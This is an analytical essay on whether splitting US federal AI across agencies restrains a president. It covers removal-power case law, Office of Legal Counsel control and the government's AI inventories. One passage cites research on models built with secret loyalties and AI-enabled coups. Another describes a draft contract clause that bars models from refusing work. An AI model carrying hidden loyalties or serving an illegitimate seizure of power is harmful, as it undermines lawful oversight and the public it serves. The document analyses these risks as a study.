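# Does splitting government AI across agencies restrain a president who commands them all?

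## What is the disagreement about?

Federal agencies in the United States run separate AI models, data stores, networks and access controls that do not readily work together. This is called technical fragmentation. The tax service, the armed forces, the immigration agencies and the health department each use AI tools for their own work, keep their own records and decide who may log in. The government's own inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch on 13 April 2026, with 1,818 of them in service or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

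People who manage government AI systems mostly want them less divided among agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects to the cost, since every separate system needs its own purchase, updates, support and training. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, worries that agencies must now build their own AI safeguards, which well-funded agencies may manage and poorly funded ones may not. Some writers on AI and political power nevertheless see a benefit in the division, reasoning that a leader who wanted to turn the government's AI against opponents would have to redirect many systems at once. The obvious objection is that the president commands all these agencies.

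### One order, twenty agencies

Suppose a president signs a one-page memorandum ordering the heads of twenty agencies to use the AI they already have to search their own files on grant recipients, contractors, borrowers and licence holders. Each agency must identify people and organisations that have publicly criticised the administration and penalise them however it can, such as by auditing them, freezing their grants or withholding their permits. Suppose also that everyone who handles the memorandum knows that punishing people for their opinions violates the First Amendment. What would stop the order from being carried out?

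Cases similar to the example have already happened without AI. *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, an assessment in the law professors Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith's newsletter Executive Functions, describes President Trump's executive orders against law firms and his administration's funding freezes against universities. Courts ruled these actions unlawful, but some of the firms and universities complied anyway, and others grew careful about crossing the administration.

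One answer, the dispersal view, is that the memorandum goes to twenty agencies and has no effect at any of them until a team there does some work. At one agency the AI summarises meetings and has no link to the grants database. At another the useful tool is on a closed network, or the supplier's contract forbids this kind of search. Somebody with administrator rights has to grant access, and somebody else has to write the instructions and look at the results. Any of these people may ask a lawyer, stall, or call a journalist. In its careful version, the view is that separation makes the order slow, hard to keep quiet and incomplete, though not impossible, and that this gives a judge time to step in.

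In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a group of legal scholars warn that AI could let the executive act so quickly and with such coordination that courts could no longer step in beforehand, leaving injured citizens to sue afterwards for whatever they could get. If speed and coordination are the danger, a government whose AI systems coordinate badly ought to be somewhat safer.

According to the rival command view, the president can control the government's AI without a central switch by ordering each of twenty agency heads to use their own system. If one refuses, the president fires him and gives the same order to an acting replacement the next morning. The agencies work at the same time, so twenty searches take about as long as the slowest one. The systems don't need to communicate with each other either, since every agency head already answers to the White House.

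The law has moved towards this view. Under the doctrine of the unitary executive, all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control the people who wield it, chiefly by dismissing them (the removal power). In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down a statute that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. Presidential control had already grown in practice. Bauer and Goldsmith write that Trump had "unprecedented vertical control over the executive branch" by the end of 2025, which they attribute to formal directives, loyalty tests, quick dismissals and senior lawyers who had once been his personal counsel. The rules on government AI also do little to restrain a president. As the army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, most of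 them come from executive orders or agency directives, which a president need not obey.

On the command view, people and the law that backs them are what stop an unlawful order. The Lawfare scholars give three reasons a human subordinate might refuse one: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president might prosecute those who comply, and employees have moral and political commitments of their own. None of these reasons applies to software. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* similarly attributes the trouble with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to the aims of the people behind its use of AI.

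### Who holds which view

Few writers fit neatly on either side. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, recommends in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that armed forces develop their AI with several independent suppliers. This is meant to guard against secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to obey somebody outside the chain of command. An executive at an AI company might build one into a model, and if that company supplied every unit, the flaw would reach them all. Forethought proposes dividing the right to command to guard against a head of state who gives orders openly. It would therefore be a stretch to cite the advice about suppliers as support for the view that dispersal restrains a crooked president.

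Having many suppliers may even help such a president. If a single company ran all the government's AI and refused to take part, its refusal would stop all twenty agencies at once. With several companies under contract, the White House can move the work to a willing one. It can also use some models without the developer's consent. DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about resigning, and Meta could not refuse because anyone can download and run that model.

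That last example comes from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer. "The real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional," Rozenshtein (2025) said in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and the presidency. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees, whatever the Constitution allows. He recalls President Truman's joke in 1952 that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein agrees with the dispersal view in thinking that this friction may protect Americans from tyranny. But he expects AI to remove it by carrying the president's preferences into every office, so he sides with the command view about the future.

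Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would be frustrated as president is limited evidence that separate computer systems restrain a president. The government Truman was describing had almost no computers, so incompatible software would not have been what frustrated Eisenhower.

### Four kinds of separation

The word "fragmentation" covers at least four arrangements, and arguments about it tend to slide from one to another.

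- Separate technology: each agency has its own models, databases, networks and log-ins.
- Separate legal authority: Congress gives the power to audit a taxpayer to one agency and the power to deport a foreigner to another. In a few cases it also shields the officials in charge from dismissal. On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling the Court upheld that shield for the governors of the Federal Reserve, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.
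- Separate staff: the officials who run an agency have their own training, habits and careers, and most of them stay when presidents go.
- Separate levels of government: states and cities have their own police, records and elected leaders, and no president can dismiss a governor.

The dispute concerns only the technology: given the same statutes, officials and states, does it matter whether twenty agencies run twenty AI systems or share one? Real cases seldom allow such a clean comparison, because an agency with its own database usually has its own administrators and privacy statute too. When an order stalls at the database, any of the three could be the cause. I suspect many critics of the dispersal view would say that much of its intuitive appeal comes from attributing to machines the resistance of the people who run them.

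### Capture and lawful direction

Both views are about capture, in which a leader or faction uses government systems for unlawful ends or to entrench power. Presidents also give agencies many legitimate orders, and there is a serious democratic argument for making those orders easy to carry out.

Chief Justice Roberts set it out in *Slaughter*. He drew on Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and on James Madison's picture of a chain in which the lowest officials depend on the highest, the highest on the president, and the president on the public. Apply that to AI. Suppose an agency's system wrongly cuts off thousands of pensions. If the agency blames the supplier, the supplier blames the data and the White House says that the agency makes its own decisions, voters have nobody to punish. If the president commands the agency,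 they do. Goldsmith presses the point on Rozenshtein in a recorded conversation: the president won an election and the bureaucracy did not, so why speak of dictatorship if the AI stays within the law? (Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is playing devil's advocate in part, but the question is a good one.)

Rozenshtein replies by asking people to imagine the same power in the hands of the politician they like least. He also describes another idea of democracy, in which the public will is expressed through the balance between president, Congress and permanent officials rather than through one man's preferences. He concedes that by this stage the argument is no longer about AI but is the old dispute over the unitary executive. The justices also disagreed about that. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that Congress and past presidents had good reason to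 keep some functions at a distance from party politics. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but noted the awkward consequence that the president now also effectively controls the power Congress has given these agencies to make rules and judge disputes.

The accountability argument is strong when a president directs agencies lawfully but weak when he captures them. Accountability works through elections, which depend on public debate, and an order to punish critics damages that debate. The argument also loses some force in a president's second term, because he cannot run again. The Court's majority did not claim otherwise. It wrote that the president is "not all powerful" and cited cases in which the Court ruled against presidents. It is consistent to want a president to control the agencies and to want judges to stop him when he breaks the law.

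Lawful policy is harder to tell from an unlawful order while the order is still new. Rozenshtein mentions a model that would score every asylum application, which a restrictive president could make stricter and a generous one more lenient. A strict setting within the statute is policy, but the same model could also be set to refuse everyone regardless of the statute, which is not. The same difficulty arises with the June 2026 memorandum in which Trump told the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The memorandum acknowledged the need to protect civil liberties, as Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported, and it banned unlawful surveillance and censorship, according to Dunya News' *US says it will speed development and use of AI* (2026). What the ban covers depends on the meaning of "unlawful",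 and lawyers inside the executive branch are the first to interpret that word. The ban is also a presidential directive, so a president can withdraw it.

Incompatible software slows a lawful order to trace contaminated medicine as much as an unlawful order to trace critics. If separation does restrain presidents, it restrains good ones too, and supporters of dispersal have to count that as a drawback.

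### What each view predicts

Some arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each of the twenty agencies has an 80 per cent chance of carrying out the order, independently of the others, so that on average sixteen do. If each agency can carry out the order alone (a parallel task), sixteen agencies punishing critics is a success for the president. If the order works only when all twenty sets of data or systems are connected (a joined task), its chance of success is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1 per cent.

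If the president dismisses the heads of the agencies that failed, and each replacement has the same 80 per cent chance of success, the joined task succeeds with a probability of about 44 per cent. After another round of dismissals, the probability is about 85 per cent. The figures are invented, but the pattern is not sensitive to them. It does depend on the assumption that the obstacle was the person dismissed. If the obstacle was a system with no link to the grants file, the new head inherits it. The dispersal view depends on many obstacles being inherited in this way and taking long enough to clear that something else intervenes, while the command view depends on them being ordinary engineering jobs that willing staff will finish.

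That gives predictions that real orders can test.

| Situation | Dispersal view | Command view |
|---|---|---|
| The president tells every agency to change its AI in the same way | Agencies move at very different speeds, and some never finish | Most agencies obey quickly, and stragglers are late for technical reasons |
| The president wants several agencies' data joined | The project stalls on formats, networks and access controls | The systems connect unless officials, courts or statutes prevent it |
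| An unlawful order fails | The cause is a system that could not do the job in time | The cause is a person who refused or a judge who ruled |
| AI takes over the work of officials | Protection lasts while the systems stay separate | Protection shrinks with the staff, however many systems remain |

Goldsmith doubts that the government has the competence to build Rozenshtein's presidential AI within three to five years. If he is right, the dispersal view could look correct for a while because federal computing projects go badly, but that would be little evidence that separation will still hold once they go well. Similarly, a president who gets his way on a lawful order within a week has not shown that he could get his way on the memorandum about critics, because officials have little reason to resist a lawful order.

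## How far does the president's legal command over agencies reach?

A president who wanted the memorandum about critics carried out would count on being able to dismiss anyone who refused. No clause of the Constitution expressly gives him this power. Article II's vesting clause places "the executive Power" in a president, and its take-care clause requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." The only removal process the Constitution spells out is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Lawyers have had to infer the president's power to dismiss officials, and over the past hundred years the Supreme Court has read that power broadly, then narrowly, then broadly again.

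### From a postmaster to a trade commissioner

President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for his back pay and lost. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that because no president can execute the laws alone, he must be free to choose the people who act for him and to remove those he can no longer take responsibility for.

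Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Congress had set up the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and allowed presidents to remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, without giving a cause. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the salary, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) a unanimous Court found for the estate. The justices reasoned that the commission worked for Congress and the courts and used none of the president's power. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies like it.

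*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended the exception but weakened the reason for it. The Court voted seven to one to uphold job protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated high officials, because it found that the protection did not unduly interfere with the president's own duties. But the Court conceded in a footnote that the Federal Trade Commission's powers would by then count as executive, at least to some degree. *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single protected director. The Court now treated removal at will as the rule, and the director fitted neither of the two exceptions it allowed, which were for expert commissions with several members and for junior officers with limited duties.

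Rebecca Slaughter sat on the same commission as Humphrey. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, which is not one of the three statutory grounds for removal. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, started from the vesting clause. He read it to mean that everyone else who uses executive power is using the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress. In 1789 its members deleted a line that made the secretary of foreign affairs removable by the president, because the line might imply that Congress was granting him a power he already had.

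The commission writes rules with the force of law, judges companies in its own hearings and sues them in federal court. Roberts then classed all of this as executive. On his account, *Humphrey's Executor* still lets Congress protect a body's members from removal, but only if the body uses no executive power at all.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the majority's theory had very little support in the text. She read the take-care clause as imposing a duty on the president and giving him no power. Hamilton, whom Roberts quoted at length, had promised during the ratification debates that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that Hamilton had changed his position by 1793 anyway. Sotomayor's argument from later practice was stronger. Congress protected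 the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission from removal at will in 1887 and kept creating similar bodies, and more than a dozen presidents accepted this. She also argued that the president still influences protected commissioners, since he often names the chair and can press his policies through the budget.

Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, described the consequence most relevant to the memorandum. His example consists of parallel tasks aimed at a company out of favour with the White House. The company might fend off an investigation by the communications regulator, he wrote, but could it then survive a hostile rule from the trade commission, a hearing inside the workplace-safety agency and a new crime announced by the securities regulator?

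The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to dozens of commissions, but a president who fires all of a commission's members may leave it unable to act. The law that lets presidents appoint acting officials does not cover members of such commissions, so he has to wait for the Senate to confirm new ones. Some commissions cannot act without a minimum number of members, and Congress could impose that rule on the others.

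### What the Court left undecided

The *Slaughter* ruling concerns the people at the top of an agency. Those who would open an AI system to a new kind of search work in lower positions, as chief information officers, security officers and database administrators. Some are "inferior officers", who hold some executive authority under a superior's supervision, and most of the rest are ordinary civil servants. The Congressional Research Service considers the legal position of both groups an open question. Since 1886 the Court has let Congress protect inferior officers from removal if a department head appoints them, and the tenure of career staff rests largely on similar old rulings. But the majority's reasoning may apply to both groups too. According to Sotomayor, the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that its logic extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career staff.

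If the protections stand, a president can remove a stubborn administrator only through the agency head, who needs grounds that the statute allows. Otherwise, the president can dismiss the administrator himself. Few people control access to any one system, so he would not have to dismiss many.

Roberts also set aside the "non-Article III courts", such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. Some of the memorandum's targets would end up before these judges, because a critic billed for tax after a vindictive audit can contest the bill in the Tax Court before paying. Sotomayor could not see why these judges should be safe from removal when the majority treats judging inside the executive branch as executive power.

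### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Five Supreme Court justices ruled against him in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*. Roberts, who again wrote the opinion, held that Cook was entitled to an account of the evidence and a chance to reply, and that a social-media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" gave her neither. Judges may review whether the cause is serious enough, and may keep a governor in office while they do so.

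Roberts defended the protection itself with history. The directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered to private shareholders, and presidents chose only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin a bank's credit. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as a continuation of that arrangement.

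Justices on both wings of the Court found this hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Sotomayor, who joined the *Cook* majority, noted in her *Slaughter* dissent that the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to a million dollars a day, which looks as executive as anything the trade commission does. The majority tried to keep the exception from growing with a footnote that declined to suggest Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

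Congress therefore could not easily copy the Federal Reserve to protect government AI from the White House. A board that could block an agency's use of AI would exercise executive power, and it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor. A board that only inspected the systems and reported to Congress would have a better chance of being upheld, since Roberts contrasted the power to sue with work of an "investigative and informative nature" done to help the legislature.

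### Dismissing an official and making the decision

In 1833 President Andrew Jackson wanted the government's deposits removed from the Second Bank. By statute the decision belonged to the secretary of the Treasury, William Duane, who refused to order the removal. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order. Could Jackson legally have given it himself?

Directive authority is the power to make a decision that a statute assigns to another official, or to dictate that decision to the official. *Slaughter* did not settle whether presidents have this authority. Under the strongest version of unitary executive theory they do, because any power Congress gives a subordinate already belongs to the president.

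Elena Kagan made a more moderate case in *Presidential Administration* (2001), a law review article she wrote as a professor, nine years before she joined the Supreme Court. She described how President Clinton, building on Reagan's example, directed agencies' regulatory work and presented the results as his own. She defended the practice on statutory grounds, arguing that when Congress gives a power to an official who serves under the president, the statute should be read to let the president direct that official unless Congress has indicated otherwise. She made an exception for independent agencies because Congress had deliberately set them apart. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan* accordingly treats her theory as distinct from both the traditional and unitary views of executive power.

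Kevin Stack, another law professor, replied in 2006 that Congress knows how to include the president when it wants to. Some statutes give a power to a secretary "with the approval of the President", and those words would be pointless if every grant to a secretary included the president anyway. Peter Strauss of Columbia reached a similar conclusion in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?*, arguing that Congress's choice of decision-maker is part of the law that the president must see faithfully executed. In ordinary domestic matters, he wrote, the president is therefore owed "Oversight, and not decision", though he accepted that the case for presidential decision is stronger in foreign and military affairs and where agencies' mandates conflict. Mendelson re-examined the statutory wording in *Another Word on the President's Statutory Authority Over Agency Action* and sided with Kagan, concluding that,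 outside the independent agencies, naming a secretary is no evidence of whether the president may direct that secretary.

The dispute matters even if the president may fire the official either way. Mendelson's essay discusses the objection that officials may resist pressure more firmly if they believe the decision is legally theirs than if they believe they are disobeying. On Strauss's view, an agency head who refuses to use an AI system against critics is doing their job, and the president must face the consequences and publicity of a dismissal. On Kagan's view, an agency head who refuses a lawful instruction is in the wrong.

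Some orders about AI involve powers Congress gave the president, and others involve powers it gave agency heads. A procurement statute lets the president set purchasing policy for the whole government, so an order to buy one company's model and drop another's has some legal basis under any theory, though courts have disagreed about how far that statute goes. But Congress made each agency's head responsible for information security. For most of the penalties in the memorandum, such as freezing a grant or refusing a permit, a statute also names the official who may impose them. Strauss's exception for conflicting mandates could blur this distinction, since almost any order that makes agencies handle AI the same way can be presented as coordination.

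A 1954 case suggests what a court might do. Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, alleged that before an immigration board ruled on his appeal, the attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" that included him. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision as long as Justice Department regulations left it to the board. He could have changed those regulations, however. Accardi later failed to prove that the list had swayed anyone, and people picked out by an AI search would have the same trouble proving that it had influenced a decision.

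*Slaughter* has also unsettled Kagan's exception for independent agencies. She exempted them from presidential direction because Congress had insulated them, and the Court has now removed the main part of that insulation. The statutes still assign the decisions to commissions, and the Congresses that passed them plainly did not expect presidents to dictate the results. A later case will have to decide whether the president's power to remove commissioners includes the power to direct their decisions.

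### Control of legal advice

An agency head who doubts that an order is legal will ask a lawyer, who also works for the president. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the White House and the agencies on what the law permits, and executive agencies treat its opinions as binding by long custom.

Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, made the hierarchy explicit. Its better-known part, which Gorsuch mentions, extended White House review of draft rules to many independent agencies. Another part makes the legal views of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive employees in their official work. They may not present a contrary reading as the government's position in regulations, guidance or court without permission from the president or the attorney general.

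Suppose the tax service's lawyers conclude that the memorandum violates the First Amendment, and the attorney general then issues an opinion calling it a lawful check on fraud. The lawyers may still disagree, but their agency's official position is now that the search is legal. The opinion does not bind judges, and in *Cook* Roberts repeated that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. But until a case reaches the courts, the president's reading is the only authoritative one.

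An opinion also relieves the people who carry out the order of much of their fear of later prosecution. The Lawfare scholars counted that fear among the reasons a subordinate might refuse an unlawful order. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the CIA could lawfully use brutal interrogation methods. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office the following year, withdrew the central memoranda, but in 2009 the next administration still promised not to prosecute interrogators who had relied on the office's advice in good faith.

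### Soldiers

Directive authority is much less controversial in the armed forces, where the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Even Strauss, who describes the president's relationship with civil officials as one of consultation in *Things Left Unsaid, Questions Not Asked*, accepts that the relationship with the military is different. By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the commanders in the field, and disobeying a lawful order is a crime.

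Military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses one risks a court martial. The presumption does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence only if he did not know it was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. This defence failed for Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had orders to kill the villagers of My Lai in 1968, and a military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973.

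The duty to disobey therefore covers only flagrantly illegal orders. In the many doubtful cases, the safe course is to obey, and many orders involving AI would be doubtful cases. Anyone can tell that an order to shoot prisoners is criminal, but an order to run 4,000 names through a search tool looks like routine staff work unless the analyst knows who the people are and why somebody wants them found.

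Unlike cabinet secretaries, commissioned officers have some protection from dismissal. A president can relieve a general of command at once, but in peacetime he cannot dismiss an officer from the service on his own authority. Dismissal normally requires a court martial.

### Does the power to dismiss carry the power to redirect?

The president's command over agencies covers most orders about AI. Statutes seldom dictate which product an agency buys, which staff may log in or which files they search first. A president who can replace the person making these choices will usually get what he wants, whether Kagan or Strauss is right.

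But the removal power does not enlarge what an office may lawfully do, so a dismissed agency head's successor is bound by the same statutes and the same First Amendment. In 1952, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Sawyer, whom Truman could have fired at any time, obeyed. Within two months the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, and Truman gave the mills back. Roberts cites that case in *Slaughter*. The same principle applies to the military. In 1804 the Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a ship on instructions that went further than Congress had allowed.

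Somebody still has to recognise that an order is forbidden. The memorandum is an easy case because it gives criticism as the reason for the search. A more careful president would order a fraud review of a list of grant recipients without saying how he had compiled it, and the order would look lawful to each agency head.

Presidents also claim a right to disregard statutes they consider unconstitutional, and the Office of Legal Counsel set out conditions for doing so in 1994. For example, the administration judged the statute forbidding Slaughter's dismissal invalid and removed her, and she was out of office for most of the fifteen months before the Court agreed.

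One statute directly addresses part of the memorandum. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice-president or their staff to ask the tax service to audit a particular taxpayer, and employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. Few laws limit the president's power to direct agencies so plainly. After *Slaughter*, however, a president's lawyers could argue that choosing whom to investigate is an executive power that Congress may not restrict. If the attorney general adopted that view, Executive Order 14215 would bind the tax service to it. A judge could reject it, but only if somebody brought a case, and a taxpayer who knew only that an audit had begun might never learn that there were grounds for one.

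## How separate are the federal government's AI systems?

Replacing an agency head does not change what the agency's software does. Somebody still has to alter a setting, a contract or a model, and the number of changes needed depends on how much the agencies already share. The best public evidence is an annual list that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, compiles from the agencies' own reports. The latest edition, which OMB posted in mid-April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025.

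### What the inventory counts

Five agencies account for just over half of the reported AI uses. Health and Human Services reported 447, NASA 425, Veterans Affairs 367, the Energy Department 340 and the Justice Department 314, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, which roughly means that a decision with serious consequences for someone is based mainly on the AI's output. Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, and the Washington Examiner reports another 114 at Justice and 55 at Homeland Security.

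The total number of disclosed AI uses is a poor measure of growth. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which a spokeswoman attributed to new reporting requirements, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. About 9 per cent of the listed uses had already ended.

It is an even poorer measure of how many separate systems there are, because each entry is a use and one product can have many uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government* points out that the Energy Department once listed the same AI word processor three times. The list can also undercount uses, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report twenty everyday uses in bulk, including drafting documents, writing code and searching the agency's own information. A tool that searches an agency's files is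 what the memorandum about critics would call for, and at many agencies it may appear only as a line on a form. OMB also asks for the supplier's name but not the underlying model, so nobody can tell from the list how many of the 3,611 uses depend on the same model.

OMB exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the AI inventory, along with national security systems elsewhere and most research. Agencies may also withhold entries that disclosure law protects, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General counts the FBI as part of the intelligence community, yet the inventory includes some FBI tools, such as software that sorts threats for its field offices. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the inventory does not cover DOGE's use of AI, and that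 more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in service lack some of the required risk-management information.

### The Pentagon's shared platforms

The inventory leaves out the armed forces, which share more of their AI than the civilian agencies do. Every combatant command (a headquarters that runs military operations) uses the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to analyse intelligence and operational data. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and it is spreading into logistics, supply and budgeting.

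In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for office work, to more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. The site began with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model from Elon Musk's companies (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform long before then, and by late September more than two million people were using it in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

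The Pentagon has approved these models for sensitive but unclassified work. Classified networks are physically separate from them, so an order that needed both would still have to bridge that gap. But the department can change either the models or the networks without outside agreement. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the deputy secretary of defence moved oversight of Maven into the Pentagon's AI office with one memo in March 2026.

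### Records, hosting and log-ins

Records are the most separate part of the civilian agencies' systems. The tax service, the Social Security Administration and the immigration agencies built their databases at different times, in different formats and under different privacy rules. This created data silos, records that one agency holds and others cannot freely search. Within statutory limits, each agency's head and information officers decide who else may see its records. Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to eliminate the silos, but a year later they were still a common complaint. ATARC's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) describes a round table at which officials said the hard part of their work was using AI amid fragmented data and complicated policies, not AI itself.

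Agencies' hosting is less separate than it looks because they rent much of their computing from a few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The chief AI officer of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, said in MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026) that many agencies have access to only one or two of these companies, which limits the models they can use. Two agencies may therefore keep their files in locked accounts that the same company operates. The locks keep the agencies out of each other's files, but any failure or policy change at the company affects both.

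An agency's own officials sign the authorisation for each system it runs. Before that, a cloud product normally goes through FedRAMP, a GSA programme that checks security for the whole government. GSA moved chatbots to the front of FedRAMP's queue because the White House's AI plan called for faster adoption, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). The White House can therefore influence which tools agencies get first without giving any agency an order.

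Agencies still largely control their own log-ins. Federal staff carry identity cards built to a common standard, but each agency keeps its own directory of accounts and decides what each account may open. An administrator with full rights can usually admit a new user within minutes. GSA runs Login.gov, a single sign-on for much of the government, but members of the public use it to reach government websites, and it doesn't open internal files. The barrier here is a few administrators at each agency, and the law on dismissing such people is unsettled, as discussed in the last section.

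### Purchasing and staff

By law, the chief information officer of each large agency must approve its technology contracts. The White House budget office's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) required civilian agencies to report these approvals monthly from May to October 2026. It also told agencies to treat purchasing data as belonging to the whole government, no longer to each agency.

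The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates through its OneGov programme as though the whole government were one customer. By May 2026, twenty companies had signed up and agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). GSA now says these deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees. Its new 27-month agreement with OpenAI, due to start in October 2026, is also open to Congress, the courts, states and tribes, on GSA's AI terms.

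A central buyer can also change the terms for every agency at once. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to make sure their contracts for language models required compliance with the administration's definition of unbiased AI. GSA then drafted a clause for its own AI contracts that would have licensed the government to use a model "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred models from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", as Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes it. A revised draft in June 2026 pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Still, the first version would have let one agency's wording remove a source of refusal from many agencies' tools. GSA can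 also withdraw a supplier. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, it ended the company's OneGov agreement for all three branches in a single step.

Agencies hire their own staff, but their AI expertise is less separate than the organisation chart suggests. Few agencies employ many people who could rebuild an AI tool. Brookings found that the government has advertised only 160 full-time posts explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details. The person who knows how to change an agency's tool may therefore work for a supplier that also serves other agencies.

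Separate staff may also build tools for the same purpose. At Health and Human Services, three agencies reported using AI to check compliance with executive orders or other administration policies. One of them, the Administration for Children and Families, has a tool that looks for grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes, and another that does the same for job descriptions. This parallel work, though small in scale, needed only the same instruction to several offices, not a shared database. Software that flags grants for departing from a president's policy would need little change to flag them for something else. FedScoop reported that OMB's deputy director for management has suggested using AI to check policy documents against "presidential direction and presidential intent".

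### The models underneath

According to OMB, more than three-quarters of the large agencies gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Agencies use many AI products, but far fewer companies make the models inside them. When several products that look separate to the agencies using them run on one company's model, the government has a shared model layer.

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case. The 2025 inventory names it 25 times, mostly in entries from the State Department and Health and Human Services. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, point out that it is also available through Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, which rents out models from several developers. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven had integrated Claude too. An official who removed every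 product with Anthropic's name on it could still be using Claude through other companies' products. Goodwin and Salem add that programmers use Claude to write software, and that nobody can reliably identify such code afterwards.

Their argument is limited because Microsoft's government editions of Copilot do not always include the same models as the commercial version. The inventory's 102 uses of Copilot therefore cannot be counted as 102 uses of Claude. Many of them probably run on models from OpenAI, on which Microsoft first built Copilot, and OpenAI's models are also on GenAI.mil and in GSA's catalogue. Agencies share models in either case, though the exact extent is unknown, possibly even to the agencies.

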